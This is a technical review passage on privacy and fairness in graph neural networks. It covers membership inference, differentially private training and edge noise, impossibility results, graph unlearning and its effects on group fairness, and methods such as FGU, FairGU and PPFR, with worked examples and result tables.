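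People in a graph can also differ in how likely they were to be in the training data. Yıldırım and Khosla (2026) argue in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* that a measure of privacy should take this into account. Suppose a researcher recruits people through their friends, and a popular person has a 50% chance of being included while an isolated person has a 5% chance. The model's output for each of them is three times as likely if they were included as if they were not. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who knows how the researcher recruited should now put the chance at 75% for the popular person and 14% for the isolated one, so the popular person's privacy is at greater risk even though the output is equally strong evidence about both.

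Yıldırım and Khosla therefore set limits on the odds that a person was included, given the model's output:

e^(−ε_L) ≤ P(included | output) / P(not included | output) ≤ e^(ε_R).

The two limits can differ because being included may be more sensitive than being left out, or the reverse. For example, a social network might train a model on users it had privately flagged as vulnerable, so inclusion would reveal the flag. If the upper limit on the odds is 2, the popular person's odds of 3 exceed it, but the isolated person's odds of 0.16 do not.

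Two groups may not be equally safe even if an attack is equally accurate for both. If one group has more connections than the other, snowball sampling will include more of its members, so an attacker can be more certain about them.

Surma and colleagues tested membership inference on fair GNNs, but none of the studies cited here compares membership risk by group in the same GNN before and after fairness training. The Pokec friendship graphs would suit this comparison, but the model would have to train on only some of the people. If it trains on the whole graph, as the GCN did on Cora, everyone is in the training data, and membership means only that a person's label was used in training.

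Such a test should measure risk for each combination of group and true label, using samples of equal size and thresholds chosen using other people's data. It should also vary how the training graph is sampled and which edges the attacker can supply. If risk rose mainly in small groups whose training accuracy had improved much more than their accuracy on new people, that would extend Chang and Shokri's explanation to graphs. If risk rose without that difference, the graph's connections would be the more likely cause.

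## What privacy noise does to fairness

Differential privacy limits how much a model can memorise about any one person, including members of the small groups that membership inference exposes most. But it works by adding noise, which can reduce accuracy more for some people than for others. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues, 2023) notes that some studies find a trade-off between privacy and fairness while others find that the two go together. Part of the disagreement comes from whether developers add the noise to the training steps or to the graph's edges, since the choice affects who loses accuracy.

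### Noise in the training steps

At each step of training a neural network, the algorithm computes a gradient for each person, meaning the change to the model's weights that would most quickly reduce its error on that person. It then moves the weights by the average of these gradients. The most common method of private training shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total. Clipping limits how much one person can influence the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

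*Privacy at a Price* (2024) explains that clipping removes more information from groups with larger gradients. These are often the groups that the model predicts badly. Suppose 90 people in a majority each have a gradient of +1 for some weight, and 10 people in a minority each have a gradient of −12. The average is −0.3, so an ordinary training step would raise the weight. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 shrinks the minority's gradients to −1 and changes the average to +0.8. The step now lowers the weight, which makes the model worse for the minority. Noise adds to the problem because the majority contributes 0.9 to the clipped average and the minority only −0.1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would usually be larger in size than the minority's contribution but not the majority's.

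Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov first demonstrated the effect in 2019, on face images and tweets. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews the studies that followed. One found that a small imbalance between groups and a loose privacy guarantee are enough to cause the effect. Another found that even an over-represented group can lose more accuracy if its gradients are larger. Very strict privacy can narrow the accuracy gap again, because the model's predictions become nearly random for every group.

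Demelius and colleagues also trained neural networks on six datasets, none of them a graph, with a privacy budget of 5. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all six. Its effect on fairness depended on the measure:

- The difference in accuracy between groups grew significantly on four of six datasets.
- The equalised odds gap grew on three of five.
- The statistical parity gap grew on two of five.
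- The difference in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, grew on one of five.

An earlier study had suggested that developers could avoid the harm by choosing settings such as the learning rate specifically for the private model, instead of reusing those that suit an ordinary one. Demelius and colleagues found this only partly true. Such tuning removed the added difference in accuracy on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, and reduced it on a dataset about income, but did not significantly change the difference on three of the other datasets. Tuning also leaks some information about the training data, and the privacy budget should account for this leak. Demelius and colleagues also tested a variant that scales all the gradients down together, so that clipping can't reverse a step as in the example above. It sometimes improved fairness, though not reliably,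 and seldom harmed it.

Mueller and colleagues point out that private training is harder for a GNN because averaging mixes each person's data into the predictions for others. In a two-layer GCN, someone with 50 friends who each have 50 friends can affect the gradients of up to 2,501 people, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that person's total influence to one gradient. A developer could cap the number of neighbours the model uses for each person, but this would remove connections only from well-connected people. Those people might then lose more accuracy than a small minority would, so results from data without a graph may not predict who loses most in a graph.

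### Gradient noise with group-robust training

*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues, 2022) reports that gradient noise can make a model fairer if developers also use group-robust training, which minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest error, rather than the average error. This method requires a group label for each person.

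Hansen and colleagues compared the two on five datasets, none of them a graph. They measured unfairness as the difference in performance between the best-served and worst-served groups. With ordinary training, a strict privacy budget of about 1 widened this gap on all five datasets. With group-robust training, they report that the same budget narrowed the gap on four. The table shows three of the five datasets. Performance is accuracy for the face images, F1 (which combines precision with the share of positives found) for the blogs, and prediction error for the earnings calls, where lower is better.

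| Data and task | Training | Gap, no noise | Gap, ε ≈ 1 | Performance, no noise | Performance, ε ≈ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face images, hair colour | Ordinary | 0.556 | 0.770 | 0.954 | 0.932 |
| Face images, hair colour | Group-robust | 0.514 | 0.056 | 0.953 | 0.873 |
| Blogs, topic | Ordinary | 0.108 | 0.136 | 0.699 | 0.648 |
| Blogs, topic | Group-robust | 0.078 | 0.077 | 0.692 | 0.630 |
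| Earnings calls, share volatility | Ordinary | 0.302 | 0.573 | 0.756 | 0.778 |
| Earnings calls, share volatility | Group-robust | 0.221 | 0.421 | 0.814 | 0.833 |

On the face images, adding noise narrowed the group-robust model's accuracy gap between its best-served and worst-served groups from 51 points to under 6, but it also lowered overall accuracy by 8 points.

The other three improvements are much weaker evidence. On the blogs, the gap fell by 0.001, far less than it varied between runs. The paper describes the improvements on the other two datasets, British and American product reviews, as small. On the American reviews, the group-robust model's F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.34, so it may treat groups alike only because it predicts badly for everyone.

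Hansen and colleagues suggest that the noise helps because it acts as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Earlier work had found that group-robust training works only with heavy regularisation. Otherwise, the model can fit every group's training records perfectly, and the method has no high-error group left to focus on. But Hansen and colleagues' noise-free models had very little regularisation, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the noise. A developer might get the same fairness from ordinary regularisation alone. The result does show that a model can combine strong privacy with a small gap between groups, at least on one dataset.

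### Noise in the edges

A developer who wants to hide connections can randomise the graph before training. The simplest method is to apply randomised response to every pair of nodes, which gives edge differential privacy. *EdgeRefine* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its first stage.

By one count, Cora has 5,278 edges, slightly fewer than the usual figure, which leaves 3.66 million unconnected pairs. At ε = 5, each pair switches between connected and unconnected with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.67%. About 5,240 true edges survive, and about 24,500 false ones appear. A paper therefore gains about 18 false neighbours on average, however many true ones it has. A paper with two true neighbours ends up with about 20, of which 10% are true, while one with 50 ends up with about 68, of which 74% are true.

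In general, for a node with d true neighbours in a graph of n nodes, the true share of the noisy neighbourhood is about

d e^ε / (d e^ε + n − 1 − d).

| ε | False edges | False neighbours per node | True share, node with 2 true neighbours | True share, node with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 984,000 | 727 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 3 | 174,000 | 128 | 1.5% | 27% |
| 5 | 24,500 | 18 | 10% | 74% |
| 8 | 1,230 | 0.9 | 69% | 98% |
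| 10 | 166 | 0.1 | 94% | over 99% |

In a graph of businesses, a node with two neighbours might be a sole proprietor and one with 50 a wholesaler. If members of one demographic group have fewer connections than others, the noise will obscure more of the information in their neighbourhoods.

The inequality is greatest at moderate privacy. At ε = 1, nearly all of both nodes' neighbours are false, and at ε = 10, nearly all are true. The inequality peaks when the number of false neighbours equals the geometric mean of the two true counts, here √(2 × 50) = 10, which happens at ε ≈ 5.6. A developer who relaxes a very strict privacy budget to recover some accuracy could therefore make the model less fair.

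A budget weak enough to keep the sole proprietor's neighbourhood mostly intact gives little privacy. At ε = 8, about 81% of the edges in the noisy graph are real, so anyone who sees an edge can usually assume it is real. The noise also does more damage in larger graphs, because people in them do not usually have proportionally more friends. In one of the Pokec graphs, where 67,000 people have about 18 friends each, noise at ε = 5 would add about 448 false friends per person.

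Deleting edges from the noisy graph doesn't help if the developer looks at each pair separately. LapGraph, a method from *LinkTeller* (2021), adds continuous noise to every pair and keeps only the pairs with the highest values. This can restore the original number of edges, but it deletes many true edges along with the false ones. Under edge differential privacy, a connected pair is at most e^ε times as likely as an unconnected pair to receive an edge. The formula above already uses that maximum ratio, so LapGraph can't improve on the shares in the table with the same budget.

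These figures show the effect on neighbourhoods, and the effect on predictions may be smaller. A sole proprietor with two trading partners gains less from the graph even without noise, so noise can take less away. GraphSAGE might also lose less accuracy than a GCN, because it can learn to give less weight to the summary of a node's neighbours. None of the studies cited here adds noise to a graph's edges and then compares a GNN's accuracy between groups. A direct test could do this on the Pokec friendship graphs at several privacy budgets, and report accuracy and both group gaps for people with few friends and people with many.

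### When false edges help

Noise in the edges could also reduce unfairness. False edges join people at random, so they weaken homophily in the sensitive attribute.

Suppose a graph the size of Cora has two groups of equal size, and a feature is 1 for everyone in one group and 0 for everyone in the other. Each person has four neighbours, and 80% of edges are within a group. The feature's average over a person's neighbours is 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, a difference of 0.6. At ε = 5, only 18% of a person's neighbours in the noisy graph are real, and the false ones come equally from both groups. The difference in averages falls to 0.11, so the neighbourhood reveals much less about the person's group.

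False edges also dilute useful information, such as whether a firm's partners pay their debts. Suppose a lender scores each firm by the average repayment record of its trading partners, and the average over all firms is 0.6. A creditworthy firm's true partners average 0.8 and a risky firm's average 0.4. With the same noise, the scores are:

| Firm | 2 true partners | 50 true partners |
|---|---|---|
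| Creditworthy | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Risky | 0.58 | 0.45 |

If the lender approves firms that score above 0.7, it approves the creditworthy firm with 50 partners and refuses the one with two. If one group's firms have fewer partners, the equal opportunity gap widens. If the lender approves firms that score above 0.5, it approves both creditworthy firms, so that gap stays at zero. The risky firm with two partners also gets a loan, but the risky firm with 50 does not. Noise moves people with few connections towards the average, which helps them if the average person gets a favourable decision and harms them otherwise.

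A real model would also use each firm's own features, which edge noise does not affect. If those features are associated with the sensitive attribute, the model may rely on them more once the graph becomes less informative. The parity gap could then stay the same or grow, even though the neighbourhoods reveal less about the group.

### Methods that repair the noisy graph

Newer methods try to recover the true edges from the noisy graph. EdgeRefine uses the Jaccard similarity of each pair of nodes in the noisy graph to estimate how likely the pair is to be truly connected. It then keeps the most likely pairs, taking most of them from pairs that have an edge in the noisy graph and a few from pairs that do not. Because it combines evidence from many pairs, it can improve on the shares in the table above.

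Ding and colleagues tested it on four graphs of papers, authors and products, with privacy budgets from 0.5 to 3.5. On Cora, a GCN classified 72% to 73% of papers correctly across that range. This result scored 0.83 on an index that mainly reflects how much of the noise-free accuracy remains, where 1 would mean no loss. The scores on two of the other graphs were 0.98 and 0.99.

The main experiments measure accuracy, stability, training time and resistance to an attack that tries to reconstruct the graph, but not fairness. They average accuracy over all test nodes, which could hide a large drop in accuracy for nodes with few connections.

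EdgeRefine's default setting might disadvantage nodes that lose all their neighbours. It keeps only 1% as many edges as the original graph had, which for Cora means 52 edges for 2,708 papers. At most 104 papers have any neighbour left, so the model has to classify nearly all the papers from their own text. Keeping more edges usually lowered accuracy further. At ε = 2, raising the setting from 1% to 50% reduced the accuracy of a GAT on Cora from 75% to 66%.

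With so few edges, hardly anyone has false neighbours, so the inequality in the earlier table largely disappears. Another may replace it, because some predictions depend on the graph more than others. Paper titles and abstracts contain plenty of information about a paper's subject, but predictions for the small firms that the Korean default model was meant for rely much more on the graph. A lender that discarded 99% of the edges could keep its average accuracy and still serve those firms badly. The few surviving edges would probably also come from dense parts of the graph, where connected people share many neighbours and their similarity stands out from the noise.

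### Noisy weights and unequal errors

*Differentially Private Graph Data Release* (Fioretto, Sen and Ziani, AISTATS 2025) studies noise in the weights of edges instead of their existence. It does not involve GNNs, but it shows how equal noise can cause unequal errors because of a graph's structure. A longer version, *Differentially Private Data Release on Graphs* (2024), contains the proofs and simulations.

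In the model, everyone knows the road network, but travel times are sensitive because they come from drivers' locations. An administrator adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to every road's travel time, changes any negative results to zero and publishes the resulting times. Drivers then choose the route that looks shortest. The error is how much longer their chosen route really takes than the true shortest route.

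If an alternative route takes α longer than the best one, and the two differ in |S| roads, the alternative looks shorter with probability

Φᶜ(α / (σ√|S|)),

where Φᶜ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Suppose the routes differ by 1 minute and by four roads, and σ is 0.5 minutes. The combined noise has a standard deviation of 1 minute, so the driver picks the worse route 16% of the time. On a trip four times as long, the routes might differ by 4 minutes and 16 roads. The noise then has a standard deviation of only 2 minutes, and the driver is wrong 2.3% of the time.

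That comparison favours long trips. But long trips usually have more alternative routes, and each is another opportunity to choose wrongly. The net effect depends on the network, so Fioretto and colleagues simulated three types and compared pairs of places by the distance between them:

- On grids, like the streets of Chicago, the closest pairs were much more likely to keep their true shortest route than the most distant pairs. The difference was largest when there was little noise, and shrank as heavy noise affected almost everyone.
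- On wheels, like the roads of Paris, the closest pairs again fared better. If the spokes were much slower than the rim, few pairs were affected, because one route was clearly the best.
- On scale-free graphs, which resemble social networks in having a few nodes with very many connections, the pattern could reverse. On the denser ones, with moderate to heavy noise, the closest pairs were more likely to end up with a route more than twice as long as the best. On sparse ones, most pairs had only one possible route, so the noise changed little.

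Changing negative values to zero adds further bias, because it raises the published times of quick roads on average and hardly affects slow ones. A route of many quick roads can therefore look slower than it is.

The simulations used artificial networks and compared pairs of places at different distances, not demographic groups. The results would matter for group fairness if, for example, poorer people lived farther from their work. For GNNs, the results support testing edge noise on several kinds of graph, because the people who lose most on one may lose least on another.

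### Whether a private model can be guaranteed fair

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, argued that differential privacy sometimes makes it impossible to satisfy equalised odds exactly. Sushant Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found an error in their proof: the model it treated as unfair gave positive predictions to everyone who was truly positive in both groups. Agarwal then proved the stronger result that if an algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy, the version without the small constant δ, and is guaranteed to produce a fair classifier, it can only produce classifiers that give everyone the same answer. This holds for any finite ε, even if the classifier only has to be approximately fair.

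The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the algorithm has some chance, however small, of producing a certain classifier from one dataset. If one person's data changes, the chance may shrink by a factor of e^ε but cannot become zero. Changing one person after another can turn the dataset into any other, so the algorithm could produce the same classifier from any data at all.
2. The algorithm guarantees fairness, so this classifier has to be fair for every possible population.
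3. If the classifier gives different answers to different people, some population exists for which it is unfair. For example, if a lender's rule is to approve incomes above £30,000, there could be a population where nearly all the women earn £29,000 and would repay, and nearly all the men earn £31,000 and would default. The rule refuses all the women and approves all the men.

The logic is sound, but the theorem requires three strong conditions. The first is pure differential privacy, where δ is zero. Private training of neural networks normally allows a small δ. Demelius and colleagues, for instance, used one in 100,000 and one in a million. When δ is positive, a classifier that has a tiny probability for one dataset can have a probability of zero for the next, so the first step of the argument fails. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) also identifies several drawbacks in these impossibility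 results, and analyses how the trade-off depends on the sizes and frequencies of subpopulations.

The second condition is that the algorithm must be fair for every imaginable population, including absurd ones. Agarwal says the result might not hold if the algorithm only had to be fair for more realistic populations.

The third is that fairness must be certain. Suppose a lender has two accurate rules, with parity gaps of 2 and 4 points, and wants to choose the fairer one privately. It measures both gaps on 5,000 women and 5,000 men. One person can change a gap by about 1/5,000, so adding Laplace noise with a scale of 0.0004 to each measurement gives pure differential privacy with a total budget of 1. The lender would choose the wrong rule only if the noise reversed the difference of 0.02 between the gaps, which is 50 times the noise scale. The chance of that is less than one in a billion billion,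 but under the theorem this procedure still counts as a failure because the chance is not zero.

Cummings and colleagues showed that the conflict can be avoided in this way, by proving that a private algorithm can learn a classifier that is approximately fair with high probability. They also gave an efficient method for doing so that keeps the classifier useful. Jagielski and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, designed two algorithms for equalised odds that allow a small δ. The simpler one adjusts a finished model's decisions and needs each person's group when it makes a decision. The other is more complex but does not need that information.

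The harm from privacy noise in these cases depends heavily on the size of the smallest group. If the lender in the example had data on only 50 women, one woman could change the gap by 2 points, and the noise would need a scale of 0.04. The lender would then choose the less fair rule 38% of the time. On a graph with few members of a minority, a developer may therefore be unable to tell which of two models treats them better while protecting their privacy, even though no theorem rules out a model that is both private and fair.

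## What deleting people's data does to fairness

Differential privacy limits in advance what a model can learn about any one person, while deletion lets people withdraw data that a model has already used. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, such as withdrawing their consent. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the EU's data protection authorities, this is one of the data protection rights people use most often. The right has exceptions, so a lender could refuse a request if the law required it to keep its loan records.

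Erasing someone's record from a database does not remove what a trained model learned from that record. The developer could retrain the model without the record, but doing this for every request would take too much computation for a large model. Graph unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen nodes or edges without full retraining.

Deletion is harder in a graph than in a table because the deleted node also affected its neighbours' predictions. In the earlier example of three businesses, P trades with Q, Q trades with R, and only P has missed a payment. After two layers of averaging, Q has a value of 0.34 and R has 0.17. If P asks for its data to be deleted, both values should fall to zero, even though neither Q nor R asked for a change. The developer must also correct the model's weights, which training adjusted to fit P's data and the averages that included it.

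### Two ways to unlearn

Partition-based retraining divides the graph into parts called shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer removes it and retrains only the model for that person's shard. GraphEraser, an early method of this kind, also learns how much weight to give each model. But no model learns from edges between shards, and the method saves almost no computation when many requests arrive together. If a graph of 1,000 people has 20 shards of 50, deleting 100 people at random will require retraining nearly every model.

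Influence-based methods, such as GIF (Graph Influence Function), keep the trained model and estimate how its weights would have differed without the deleted data. Kose, Mateos and Shen (2025), in *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs*, use an update of the form

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ.

Δ is the gradient of the model's error on the old data minus the gradient on the new data, added up over the training nodes. H measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. A node contributes to Δ if the deletion removes it or changes the average over its neighbourhood. The update is much faster than retraining but usually only approximates its result.

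### How deletions can shift fairness

Suppose a lender's training graph has 900 men and 100 women, and 60% of each group repaid their loans. The average woman is connected to eight women and two men. The table shows what happens if 50 people have their data deleted.

| Who leaves | Women left | Men left | Repayment rate among women left | Average woman's neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 900 | 60% | 8 women, 2 men |
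| 50 people at random | 95 | 855 | about 60% | 7.6 women, 1.9 men |
| 50 women at random | 50 | 900 | about 60% | 4 women, 2 men |
| 50 women, 40 of whom had repaid | 50 | 900 | 40% | 4 women, 2 men |

Little changes if the requests come from everyone, but if they come only from women, the model has half as many examples of women to learn from and averages over fewer neighbours for each woman who remains. This makes its predictions for women less reliable, while its predictions for men hardly change. In the last row, the women who remain also look like worse borrowers than women in general, so a model that learns this difference will refuse more of them.

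One-sided deletion does not always make a model less fair. In the third row, the share of men among the average woman's neighbours rises from 20% to 33%. Her neighbourhood therefore reveals less about her sex, which could narrow the parity gap.

Deletion can also reduce the privacy of those who stay. Each remaining woman now provides 2% of the data about women instead of 1%, and people in small groups tend to be more exposed to membership inference attacks. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which other records became more vulnerable after researchers removed those most vulnerable to these attacks.

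### Measured effects of one-sided deletion

In *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing*, Liu, Poduval and colleagues (2025) tested one-sided deletion on a two-layer GCN. They drew 10% of nodes and 10% of edges from the disadvantaged group and unlearned them with GraphEraser and GIF. They also retrained the model from scratch on the remaining data. The table gives the parity gap in percentage points, including for FGU, their proposed method.

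| Graph | Before deletion | Retrained | GraphEraser | GIF | FGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 36.7 | 32.7 | 47.1 | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| Credit | 11.5 | 18.3 | 24.4 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
| Pokec-n | 7.8 | 18.2 | 18.6 | 14.3 | 2.1 |

The parity and equal opportunity gaps widened on all three graphs with both GraphEraser and GIF. On Credit, for example, the equal opportunity gap rose from 9.6 points to 17.3 with GraphEraser and to 16.4 with GIF.

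The retrained models help separate the effect of losing data from that of the unlearning method. On Pokec-n, retraining widened the parity gap about as much as GraphEraser did, so the lost data probably explains most of the change. On German Credit, retraining narrowed the gap slightly, so the unlearning methods seem to have caused the increases there. GraphEraser's increase may not be due to deletion, because its models were trained on shards of the graph, while the "before" model was trained on the whole graph.

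The results also varied widely between runs. The gap for GIF on Credit had a standard deviation of 20.3 points, larger than its average. The increases in the parity gap are clearest on Pokec-n, while those on German Credit could be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues deleted only 5% of nodes and edges on German Credit, the gap shrank with every method.

They also deleted 10% of the data from the advantaged group on German Credit. They describe this as introducing less bias, but the gap fell to 16.4 points with retraining and 17.4 with GIF, less than half its original size. In this case, which group's data was deleted affected the gap more than the unlearning method did.

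### Repairing fairness during retraining

FGU is a partition-based method that penalises unfairness at two levels. When it retrains a shard's model, it penalises the parity gap within that shard. It then measures the combined model's parity gap on the whole graph and adds a penalty for that gap to every shard's training.

The second penalty is needed because a model can be fair within its own shard but unfair to people in other shards, whose predictions it also affects. Shards can also be too small to measure fairness reliably. In a shard of 50 people with 15 women, a parity gap has a standard error of about 15 points, so a penalty based on that shard alone would mostly penalize random variation.

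FGU reduced the parity gap to between 2 and 4 points on the three graphs, well below its level before deletion. Most of this benefit probably comes from the fairness penalty, because full retraining with such a penalty also reduced the gap, to between 4 and 7 points. FGU's main advantage over retraining is speed. It took 3.1 seconds instead of 6.2 on German Credit, and 4.2 instead of 22.2 on a graph of criminal defendants. However, the times in the paper's text differ from those in its table.

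Compared with ordinary retraining, FGU lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on German Credit, 1.8 on Credit and 2.5 on Pokec-n. It also needs the sensitive attributes of the people who remain, so the organisation has to keep that data to process other people's deletions fairly.

*Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025) describes another method, FROG, which changes the graph during unlearning. Up to a set number of changes, it removes edges that make the deleted data harder to forget and adds edges that keep the representations fair. On a graph of businesses, however, an added edge could mean that a firm's credit score is based partly on a customer it never had.

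### FairGU

Luo, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *FairGU*, instead train a fair model from the start and then try to delete data without disturbing its fairness. The training resembles FairGNN's, with an estimator for missing sensitive attributes, an adversary and a covariance penalty.

To delete someone's data, FairGU measures how important each weight is to the deleted data and to all the training data. A weight's importance is its average squared gradient, which is high if a small change in the weight would greatly affect the model's error. FairGU shrinks weights that are much more important to the deleted data. With a typical setting, a weight of 0.8 that is four times as important to the deleted data as to the training data would shrink to 0.2.

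Luo and colleagues deleted 5% of nodes from three graphs and compared FairGU with a version that had no fairness training.

| Graph | Parity gap, without fairness training | Parity gap, FairGU | Accuracy, without fairness training | Accuracy, FairGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | 5.2 | 0.7 | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| Pokec-z | 7.1 | 1.1 | 66.9% | 67.6% |
| Income | 7.3 | 0.4 | 80.9% | 80.4% |

The models were therefore fair after deletion and lost little accuracy. But Luo and colleagues do not report the same model's fairness before and after deletion, so the results do not show how much deletion would have harmed fairness or how much of that harm FairGU prevented. They also do not say that the deletions came mainly from one group, which is the harder case.

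FairGU requires careful tuning of how many weights it shrinks and by how much. Its estimator learns from people's known sensitive attributes, so an organisation that keeps the estimator would also need to remove deleted people's influence from it.

### Unlearning used to remove bias

Kose and colleagues instead use unlearning to make a model fairer, by removing data that makes it unfair. The developer can then correct a trained model with one update rather than retraining it.

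To delete features, they remove the ones most correlated with the sensitive attribute from every node. They prove that these correlations limit how far apart the groups' average raw scores can be. Removing five such features from German Credit reduced the parity gap from 34.7 to 9.5 points, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 60%. Removing five random features left the gap at 32.6. On Credit, removing the five most correlated features reduced the gap from 21.2 to 11.0 points and raised accuracy from 67.6% to 69.8%. Across four graphs, the update was 12 to 23 times as fast as retraining.

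When deleting edges, the method chooses those between people in the same group, starting with people who have few edges. Losing one such edge changes the mix of groups more in a small neighbourhood than in a large one. Removing 10% of edges reduced the measures of bias by up to 40%, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. However, people with few edges lose a larger share of their neighbourhood, so a developer should check whether the model becomes less accurate for them.

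The method's guarantee, which has the same form as differential privacy, limits how far the updated model can differ from a retrained one. But it requires adding noise during the original training, and it covers only linear models or the final linear layer of a more complex model.

### What an unlearned model can still reveal

Approximate unlearning can leave traces of the deleted data. In *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed edges from GNNs with three approximate methods and tested whether an attacker could identify those edges. The attacker had the updated model's predictions and some knowledge of the graph, but not the original model. On all four graphs, the attack did far better than guessing. It would probably still succeed to some extent after perfect retraining, because connected people often resemble each other. The experiment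 covered only edges and did not test partition-based retraining.

Studies disagree on how well GraphEraser resists membership attacks, which try to tell whether a node was in the training data. After deleting 5% of nodes from Pokec-n, Liu and colleagues found that such an attack was right 68.9% of the time, while Luo and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.53, close to guessing. Liu and colleagues' result is hard to explain, because GraphEraser retrains the affected models without the deleted data. FGU does the same, and the attack on it was right only 51.8% of the time.

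### How one-sided real requests are

Cianfarani and Cohen argue that developers should not expect deletion requests to be random, because whether people make them depends on their characteristics and social circles. People may also coordinate their requests, as when members of an authors' guild vote to withdraw their books together. In tests on image classifiers, requests chosen for their effect on the model did clearly more damage than random ones.

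Unlearning from trained models is not yet ready for large-scale use, so the best evidence comes from people withdrawing their data in other settings. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, studied patients in England who refused to let the health service use their records for research and planning. About 1.34 million people opted out in one month in 2021, after the government announced a new database of patient records. By the end of June, the rates were:

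- 5.5% of women and 4.4% of men
- 6.4% of people in their thirties and 2.8% of those aged 90 or over
- 11.4% in Oldham and 2.3% in Doncaster, the areas with the highest and lowest rates.

The rates had no clear link to how deprived an area was. An earlier analysis found higher rates among Black people than among White or Asian people.

These differences are much smaller than those in the experiments, where every deletion came from one group. The opt-outs reduced women's share of the available records only from 49.9% to 49.6%. The differences between areas matter more for a graph, because people often have friends nearby. On average, someone with 20 local friends would lose about two of them from the data in Oldham, but fewer than one in Doncaster.

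Deletion requests are also becoming easier to make in large numbers. California residents can now use one platform to tell more than 600 data brokers at once to delete their data, and MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reports that over half a million people had registered by August 2026. That total does not show whether some groups registered more than others, so an organisation that receives many requests should repeat its fairness audit after processing them.

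## Methods that pursue fairness and privacy together

Most methods described so far pursue either fairness or privacy, and change the other only as a side effect. Few aim for both, and in 2025 Surma and colleagues still listed the combination as future work. The most detailed tests come from Zhang and colleagues, who tried to make GNNs fairer between individuals without making edges easier to steal. They compared a simple combination of existing methods with their own method, PPFR (Privacy-aware Perturbations and Fairness-aware Reweighting).

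### Edge noise with a fairness penalty

In the simple combination, the developer randomises the graph's edges for edge differential privacy, then trains a model on the noisy graph with the bias score added to the training loss from the start. The table shows how the results differ from an ordinary model's. The first three rows are for a GCN, and their accuracy figures come from the paper's composite score.

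| Graph | Change in bias | Change in attack AUC | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | −74.5% | −18.2% | −43% |
| Citeseer | +38.7% | −15.9% | −28% |
| Pubmed | −45.9% | −33.4% | −29% |
| Enzymes | −58.1% | −34.1% | −37% |
| Credit | +2,776% | −37.4% | −3% |

The attack became much less accurate on every graph, but usually the model did too. On Cora, the share of papers that the model classified correctly fell from 86% to about 49%. A model that barely distinguishes the classes makes similar predictions for every node, which lowers the bias score and gives an attacker less information. The improvements in fairness and privacy on Cora may therefore mostly result from the model's poor classification.

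Bias rose on Citeseer and Credit despite the penalty, reaching nearly 29 times its original level on Credit. Noise can raise bias because it gives similar nodes different neighbours. Suppose two papers in Cora cite each other and share their other three neighbours. If each paper also counts as its own neighbour, both have the same five neighbours, so their Jaccard similarity is 1 and averaging gives them the same value. With noise at ε = 5, each gains about 18 false neighbours, few of which are shared. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 across papers, the difference between the two averages now has a standard deviation of about 0.26.

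The penalty may be too weak to correct this. In the noisy graph, the two papers share five neighbours out of 41, so their similarity is only 0.12. A penalty based on that graph would pull them together about an eighth as strongly as before. It would also pull together papers that share only false neighbours.

Noise also reduces bias, because it moves every node's average towards the average for the whole graph. Whether it raises or lowers bias overall probably depends on how much bias the ordinary model had. If that model's predictions for similar nodes were already almost equal, even a small disturbance could multiply the bias score. That might explain the result on Credit, but the paper gives only the relative change there.

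Taking the similarities from the true graph would avoid the weakened penalty, but it would break the privacy guarantee. *LinkTeller* explains that the guarantee holds because both training and prediction use only the noisy graph. Zhang and colleagues don't say which graph they used for the similarities. They also refer to *LinkTeller* for the privacy settings without stating ε, so the strength of the guarantee behind these results is unclear.

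With GraphSAGE on Pubmed, the combination reduced the attack's AUC by only 0.6%. Zhang and colleagues explain that GraphSAGE samples each node's neighbours, so few of the false edges affect training. Another possible reason is that GraphSAGE can rely on a paper's own text. Papers that cite each other often cover the same subject, so the model's predictions for them would be similar even if it had never used the citation.

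### How PPFR works

PPFR adds fairness and privacy only after the model has learned to predict well:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model on the true graph.
2. Influence functions estimate how each labelled node affects the model's bias and accuracy.
3. An optimisation chooses a new weight for each labelled node.
4. The developer adds edges between nodes with different predicted labels.
5. The developer continues training with the new weights and edges, for 10% to 25% as many passes through the data as in the first step.

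For the second step, let b_v be the estimated change in bias if node v counted one extra time in training:

b_v = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_v(θ).

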